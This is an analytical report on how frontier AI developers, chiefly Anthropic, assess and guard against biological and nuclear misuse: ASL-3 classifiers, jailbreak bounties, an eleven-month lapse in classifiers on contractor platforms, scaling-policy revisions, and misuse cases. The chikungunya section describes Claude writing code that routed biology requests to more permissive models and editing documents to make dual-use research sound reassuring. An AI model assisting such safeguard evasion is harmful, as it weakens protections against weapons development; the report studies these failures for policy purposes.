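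The score had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been above the 2.8 threshold. In this case the developer used its discretion to apply stronger protections than its own threshold required. A regulator that enforced the threshold mechanically would have accepted the weaker ones.

Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It gives ASL-3 protections to any model that matches Opus 4 on automated tests, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on one long virology task, above the threshold of 0.8. The policy saves money without lowering protection, but it left Anthropic with no measurement of how much its strongest model helped a beginner. Anthropic acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about the risk, partly because it does not know how skilled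 attackers are and must test with harmless stand-ins.

The evidence on new weapons was mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Yet protocols that experts wrote with its help contained several critical errors on average. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 such errors would be enough to rule out the danger. Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

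Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to cover everything that might help with a new weapon. It argued that doing so could hold back useful life sciences research, and that it was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth that loss. The company made this trade-off alone, although the public has a stake in both the research and the reduction of risk.

### The seven safeguards

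ASL-3 models have seven named safeguards in addition to their training to refuse harmful requests. Several deal with jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many questions. The table summarises what Anthropic reported in February.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Programs check requests and answers as they pass, and block dangerous ones | Anthropic has had to revise them repeatedly |
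| Offline monitoring | Slower, more thorough programs search past conversations | Anthropic "de-emphasized" it because the results were not useful enough to act on |
| Access controls | Staff vet users who have a legitimate need for a model without the classifiers | One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions |
| Bug bounty | Outside hackers earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak | They test against eight questions |
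| Threat intelligence | Contractors search hidden parts of the web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | Finding nothing may only mean that they could not get in |
| Rapid response | Staff fix jailbreaks that come to light | Fixes took longer than Anthropic had hoped |
| Weight security | Controls make the model's weights hard for most attackers to steal | Sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers are outside its aim |

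Anthropic also offers a version without the classifiers on secret US government networks. The government's security clearance replaces the company's vetting there, so the company and the government already share the duty of vetting users.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, as Anthropic did to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) classes this as "capability limitation", which keeps a model from having dangerous knowledge or abilities. Someone who stole the weights might restore the missing knowledge with further training. The Forum does not say which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

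Anthropic's verdict of "very low" depends on the assumption that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that keep working without making the answers worse. It had predicted that a publicly known jailbreak of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none since launching its upgraded classifiers in May 2025.

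If the assumption is wrong, this record is less reassuring. An attacker who could get a detailed plan in one session, or save the answers from one day when the jailbreak worked, would lose little when it stopped working. Anthropic concedes that it is less confident in its safeguards if short conversations give significant help, though it says the classifiers are meant to block those as well.

### Published results from developers and outsiders

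Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24 per cent more computing power. Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times so that they need less computing power and are harder to defeat.

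A block rate is hard to convert into a measure of protection. If every attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Someone who needed correct answers to 30 different questions would find it much harder, and might lose their account before getting them all. Real attempts are also not independent, because a method that works once may work again. The figure therefore shows that the classifiers stop most known types of attack, but not how much uplift a determined person would still get.

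Outsiders have found weaknesses that Anthropic's own tests missed. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a demonstration system, and four people got past all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's bug bounty has attracted more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. They and other outside testers found further jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent by February 2026. In the company's limited testing, most of these jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially.

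The hackers are independent, but they sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic decides what to publish about their results. An evaluator that publishes its own findings gives the public a better check. SecureBio asks developers for a version of a model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for another without safety filters, so it can assess what an attacker would gain by defeating the filters. It has published some of its assessments independently of the developer, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

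Most of the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' trial recalled little trouble getting sensitive information from several companies' models. This evidence is less controlled, but it suggests that protection across the industry may be weaker than one developer's strongest safeguard.

### Eleven months without classifiers

A safeguard that performs well in tests gives no protection where it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing Anthropic's August risk report, reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

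Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

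This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap on a large scale, but its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps exist.

Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It had described regularly testing whether its classifiers blocked the same content on its own service and on two cloud providers' services, but those tests did not reveal the problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has corrected its February assessment from "very low" to "low" because it had not counted the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

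In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Who decides on release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Going ahead requires the approval of the board and the Trust only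 if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

Outside review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. Crossing a biological threshold would not by itself trigger a review. The Trust may ask for a review at any time, but did not for the August report, according to The Next Web.

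Reviewers with access find mistakes. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, which is separate from the weapons chapters, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Other reviewers work from published material, including MCNAIR, whose *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new tests for expert-level biological threats with third parties, run more trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments.

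Other leading developers use similar thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum finds that published frameworks typically contain slight variations on one biological threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. The "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is close to this. The framework's "Critical" level covers models that could help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without human involvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a single CBRN level, which a model reaches if its help would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

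The companies' procedures differ more than their thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind gives the task to internal councils. None of the three frameworks gives an outside body a veto.

### How the frameworks score

Graders at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, compared these documents with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

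Even the best framework had serious gaps. Every company, including Anthropic, scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Cohere mentioned a related role without explaining it.

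Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who could veto a decision. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded this way. This matters more now that European Union and California laws refer to company frameworks.

A company with a low score may still behave carefully, because the graders assessed only what the documents contained, not what the companies did or how well their measures worked. Scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark was demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. It is more useful to compare companies with what their rivals already promise. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies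 could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

### Promises that changed

Anthropic's top score was for a framework that it replaced two months later. That framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. The company also turned some planned protections, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry, but it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

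Anthropic's reason was competition. If one developer stops while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

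This is the collective-action problem that Saeri and colleagues describe, and Anthropic's argument may well be right. But it is also an argument against relying on voluntary promises, since the pledge lapsed once Anthropic thought keeping it could become expensive. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the mistake was to make such specific commitments.

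Anthropic's public log of changes also lists smaller ones, some of which made the policy stricter. In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, having previously excluded only those working for a state. By 2026 it had also largely set aside offline monitoring, which it had planned in 2024 as one of four main layers of defence. It made the policy stricter by introducing the risk reports, giving the Trust the power to request outside reviews, and granting exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation.

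In the change most directly relevant to weapons, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote in its log that the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind. In August, The Next Web reports, the company said its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

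Under the old wording, the same models might well have crossed the threshold. When a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. The new definition is more precise, and there are good reasons to revise a test as knowledge improves. Still, Anthropic itself rewrote the condition for restricting its own product. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi (2026) accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants a much higher bar for it, especially when a model is about to trigger them.

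Vague terms can have a similar effect without any revision. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic broke its own policy when it gave Mythos to launch partners and about 40 other organisations. The dispute is partly over whether this counted as a public release, which the policy did not define. Because the policy is voluntary, no court or regulator can settle the question.

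### A common standard for safeguards

Clearer definitions would not be enough, because developers also lack an agreed way to judge whether their safeguards work. GovAI published this finding in June 2026 in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It makes seven recommendations:

- Two would make companies comparable. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless requests, and would report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
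- One would have developers assess every major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
- Two concern change over time. Developers would specify how safeguards strengthen as uplift grows within a capability level, and explain how they reassess them after new findings.
- Two would protect legitimate science through trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight where the model's own restrictions are looser.

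Anthropic's experience supports several of these. A separate assessment of each platform might have exposed the missing classifiers on the contractor service, if that service had been on the list of platforms to assess. Opus 4 and the more capable Opus 4.6 both have ASL-3 protections, so an outsider cannot tell from the label alone whether the safeguards have improved enough to match the model's capabilities.

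GovAI acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete. Current evaluations concentrate on safeguards built around the model and do not cover all the access controls and monitoring. GovAI sketches how evaluators could eventually combine all the parts into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. Companies could adopt the recommendations voluntarily, but a shared benchmark is useful only if all of them report against it, including those that expect to do badly.

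### Whether companies can mark their own work

The main arguments for leaving these duties with developers are still developers' speed and knowledge. Anthropic contained the stolen access within 90 minutes, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted. An official who had only the February report would not have known that the contractor platforms mattered, because the company's own experts had overlooked them.

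Voluntary reporting has also revealed facts that a defensive company might have withheld. thezvi, a frequent critic of Anthropic's safety claims, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts when it did not have to. A badly designed penalty could discourage this candour, so a regulator would need to punish concealment more heavily than an honest report of a mistake.

However, Anthropic itself chose the threats, set the thresholds, ran or commissioned most of the tests and decided that the result was acceptable. It also judged that its continued development of AI benefits society, partly because success keeps it in a position to do useful things. That judgement may be correct, but few companies would conclude the opposite about themselves. Despite its superior knowledge, Anthropic left one service without classifiers for eleven months, and its published assessment was too favourable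 while the gap went unnoticed.

One company's caution also does not bind other companies. The cautious early release of Mythos gave defenders time to prepare for its hacking ability, but SecureBio describes this as an ad hoc success that depended on a single company choosing to act responsibly.

Anthropic largely accepts this point in its own policy. It writes that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which companies must make a case for the safety of their systems and which cases are good enough. Developers would still build the safeguards and supply most of the evidence, but they would no longer make the final decision on whether either was adequate.

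## Anthropic's 2026 report on biological misuse of Claude

After releasing a model, a developer has to identify who is misusing it and decide how to respond. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers hacking, propaganda, fraud and other misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. One chapter describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before.

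Anthropic does not allege that any of the scientists meant harm. Their work was dual-use, meaning the same results could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The company withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, partly because naming them could put the scientists in danger. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's account against other evidence.

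| Research | Claude models | What the classifiers did | What Anthropic learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Not specified | Blocked the requests | The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | The plan was at an early stage, but the group probably had virus samples |
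| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Let the requests through | The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
| Software to design molecules based on animal venoms | Not specified | Mostly let the requests through | A state supported the research, which had medical aims |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | Not specified | Mostly let the requests through | The researcher wanted official progress reports to stay vague about the toxin |

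None of the five cases involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in every case. A blocked request led it to the chikungunya research, and it traced the orthopoxvirus account to a group of accounts it had already banned. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the other three.

### The chikungunya case

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, which can last for months. In May 2026 someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help biologists prepare vaccines and treatments, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

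Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Staff investigated anyway, because the applicants appeared to be civilian researchers but proposed to do the work at a military research institute.

Anthropic found that the request had come through a platform built on several companies' models. Its users were life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform's developers knew that Claude's refusals bothered these customers, so they built a fallback that automatically sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

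Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that hid the users' location, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers still reached Claude through partner services that do not keep the content of conversations.

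The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented the task as harmless. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described it in more reassuring terms. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The classifier therefore worked as intended, and the researchers continued their work anyway. Anthropic could deny them Claude's help with the application for a while, but it could not stop them from asking another company's model. If that model was nearly as good, the block removed little of the uplift they got from AI overall.

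### What Anthropic could see and what it could not

Anthropic could read many of the conversations, link accounts that appeared unrelated and ban them all. It may sometimes have known more about the work than the scientists' funders did. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude what the work involved but asked it to keep the progress reports vague. Anthropic expects AI companies to continue to see evidence of threats that is unavailable to governments.

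Anthropic could not establish what the research was for. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work, but armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers.

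Even a frank conversation with the scientist might not reveal whether the research is for a weapon, because a user can be honest with Claude and not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Anthropic has no power to inspect a laboratory, demand its records or question its director. A government can do these things on its own territory, but it has to rely on intelligence and diplomacy abroad, and in this case the foreign state might have paid for the research. A government is better placed than Anthropic to judge intent, but it may also fail in cases like these.

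### Whether the safeguards worked

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) thinks we most need to know what the AI could and could not help a particular person do. He says most people who read such a disclosure conclude either that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly accessible or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about, and he thinks neither conclusion answers that question.

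The bird flu case is the best evidence for the reassuring view. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with weak models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and far less help than a stronger model would have. However, nobody compared the researcher's progress with and without Claude.

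Anthropic banned the users after Claude had already helped them, so Volz's headline and others that said it had "blocked" the efforts were only partly right. In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although knowing how to weaken a virus can also help someone strengthen it. They also allowed most of the venom and toxin work, as Anthropic had intended, because it had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

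The alarming view also has some support. The users were trained, and at least some had access to laboratories and probably to dangerous viruses, so they faced fewer of the practical obstacles that stopped most of the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites scientists who doubt that chatbots alone make such weapons easy to produce but think AI could become far more dangerous when used by people with technical expertise.

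Trained people also need the help least. A virologist can write a grant application without Claude, so a faster draft may save a few weeks without letting the virologist do anything new. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want its models for dual-use research and evade its controls to get them, not that Claude has brought a biological attack close.

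Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard where the same request may be beneficial or harmful. It wants to offer advanced biological abilities only through trusted access, based on evidence about the account and the institution behind it. It also wants to keep enough data to detect misuse. Using partner services that retain no data makes this harder, because the developer cannot go back and investigate suspicious conversations.

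### Why five cases give no detection rate

Anthropic's detection rate can't be calculated from the report, because Anthropic knows how many cases it found but not how many occurred. Suppose it found five serious cases. Its detection rate would be 83 per cent if six had occurred, but 10 per cent if there had been 50.

Anthropic also chose the five cases as notable examples, so they are not a complete count. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The search would miss scientists who concealed such a link, and people with the most to hide are probably the hardest to find. If next year's report contains ten cases, readers will not know whether misuse doubled or Anthropic searched more thoroughly.

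An independent evaluator could measure how many dangerous conversations Anthropic misses by secretly planting 100 of them and counting how many the company finds. Anthropic may already have some data like this, because its search of the contractor platforms found transcripts from deliberate safety tests. If the company knows how many such tests took place there, it can calculate what share of them the search missed.

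Two teams could also search the same logs separately. If one finds 20 cases, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25 different cases, so about five remain undetected. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all cases are equally easy to find. Skilled deception would fool both teams, and the estimate would then be too low. A regulator could still require such tests, and the public would learn more from their results than from a selection of cases.

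### When a company should tell the authorities

Anthropic informed governments about the chikungunya platform although it could not show that anyone intended harm. OpenAI appears to have a higher threshold for reporting misuse. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from July 2026, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of the incidents to the authorities, and no law required it to.

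Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that OpenAI told the *Journal* it refers such queries to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. Most of the queries concerned poisons. Some users may have been curious or testing the system, and sending hundreds of names to the police would put innocent people under suspicion. But OpenAI alone decides which queries are credible dangers, and it has less information than the police.

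A case outside biology shows how serious a mistake can be. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police allege that this person killed eight people the following February. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* adds that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that its lawyers argued for users' privacy when staff wanted to refer more.

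The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers of designated models to report certain dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. These include capabilities that could give CBRN uplift to people who would otherwise lack the ability, and near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. The bill doesn't clearly require developers to report suspicious users.

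The chikungunya request might well fall outside both categories, because the users were trained virologists and a safeguard, not luck, stopped Claude from helping with the application. The Secretary of Commerce could add categories by regulation. A duty focused on users would need a different trigger, such as a stated wish to hurt someone or an attempt to obtain materials.

It is also unclear which authority should receive a report. Police can act on a threat to poison a relative, but a military laboratory abroad is a matter for intelligence agencies, and assessing its research requires biologists. Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks, while the arrangements for cyberattacks are more developed. Hersman lists several proposals to fix this, including a single federal body that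 would gather information about AI risks. That body could also pass companies warnings drawn from classified information.

### How companies warn one another

A banned user can turn to a competitor, so a ban is more effective if the competitor hears about it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared all three kinds of information and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement, and the update gives no figures that would clarify this.

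The agreement has gaps that matter for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines a "threat" as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The chikungunya platform fits that definition, but a customer who openly asks alarming questions from a legitimate account may not.

The Forum also has only six member firms, its executive director told Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). It plans to try sharing with other developers, but for now a platform whose requests are refused can send them to a company outside the group. A regulator could require every developer in its jurisdiction to take part, but not those abroad.

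Published reports are a slower form of warning, but anyone can read them. OpenAI issues them too, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, leads with covert influence operations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the company disclosed Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns in October and shared information on both with the authorities. The public learned about OpenAI's biological cases from a newspaper. Anthropic also mentions a threat tracker from Google, but that tracker covers attempts to copy AI models.

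### Who answers for a wrongful ban

Anthropic told Volz that it preferred caution because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. If it mistakenly cuts off a legitimate scientist, the company loses one customer, but the scientist loses a research tool and other people lose any benefits the work would have brought them.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from places where it does not offer the service, so it did not need to decide whether the science was dangerous. It could not use that ground against a virologist in London or Boston with an equally ambiguous project, and would have to judge the research itself. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objects that companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without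 any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

Sharing intelligence makes errors more harmful, because one company's mistake could cut a scientist off from every major model and draw the attention of the security services. Trusted access would prevent some errors, but someone still has to decide which institutions to trust. Weber wants to deny researchers from Russia, China and North Korea any access to these models. That is a foreign policy decision, and a government is better placed than a company to make it and answer for it.

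For individual bans, the developer has to act first because an investigation could take months. A regulator could then require it to tell the user about the ban and to let an independent reviewer with access to the logs reconsider the decision. The reviewer might have to keep some of the reasons secret to avoid teaching others how to evade detection, but the scientist could at least appeal to someone other than the company that imposed the ban.

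## Government specialists who test company models

A developer may be able to read every conversation on its service and still not know how dangerous an answer is. This is clearest with nuclear weapons, because US law keeps much of the knowledge of how to design them secret. An AI company's staff may not be allowed to see the information they would need to check a model's answers. Officials cannot mark the answers for them, because confirming a correct guess would reveal the secret. The government therefore has to help model the nuclear threat, however trustworthy the company is.

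### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts checked whether people could misuse the model for purposes such as developing weapons, and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

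After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier together. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into a program that labels conversations in real time.

Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

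In preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right. About 73 per cent of the test prompts must have been harmful, because the only errors were missed harmful prompts and the overall error rate of 3.8 per cent is about 73 per cent of the 5.2 per cent miss rate. In real use, by contrast, nearly all conversations are harmless.

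False alarms therefore matter more in practice than the test suggests. If Anthropic used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but red-teamers write deliberately alarming prompts, and Anthropic's announcement gives no detection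 rate for real traffic.

Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. In its announcement, Anthropic named no company that had done so and left the decision to each developer. The NNSA could offer its list to every American developer, and a legislature could require them to use it, but Anthropic has no power to do either.

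The partnership divides the duties sensibly. The NNSA models the threat and decides what counts as dangerous, while Anthropic builds the classifier and monitors use. The weak point is checking, because Anthropic cannot know what the NNSA left off its list of dangerous content to protect secrets, and the NNSA has validated the classifier on artificial conversations.

The right division of work between companies and government depends on the CBRN category. The state's knowledge exceeds that of companies most on nuclear weapons, but a model's help probably matters least there because states guard the material. Most of the relevant biology and chemistry is in published papers, so the state's advantage in those fields lies in its laboratories and its intelligence about who is seeking weapons. OpenAI, for example, has worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on how AI performs in laboratory settings,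 according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

### What the American and British institutes test

Two government bodies do most of the testing of company models outside the nuclear field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce. By October 2026 CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023.

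CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

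These arrangements let officials compare a model's abilities with what they know about real threats, which outside evaluators without a security clearance cannot do. The public sees few of the results. For instance, CAISI evaluates OpenAI's models for chemical and biological abilities, but its published reports on named models mostly cover Chinese ones.

UK AISI gives a fuller account of its methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute has two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48 per cent on the chemistry set and 38 per cent on the biology set. The best models scored about 60 per cent higher than the biology experts, which implies a score of roughly 61 per cent, and had a smaller lead in chemistry.

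The institute also asks models to write laboratory instructions, which graders score out of ten on whether they could work. It had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024. Newer models can also diagnose problems from photographs of an experiment, and began to outperform experts at this in mid-2025.

One UK AISI study directly measured how much models help people. Non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure, some using frontier models and the rest using only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rose by a smaller factor than the odds, but UK AISI does not give the actual rates. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the model group's rate would have been about 54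 per cent, or 2.7 times as high.

This result fits the pattern in the other trials, where models helped far more with written tasks than with laboratory work. UK AISI also reports that in its internal studies, beginners with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more did better. But it had not published those studies in full, and more determined participants may have both asked more questions and done better, so Hong and colleagues' randomised trial is still better evidence about laboratory work.

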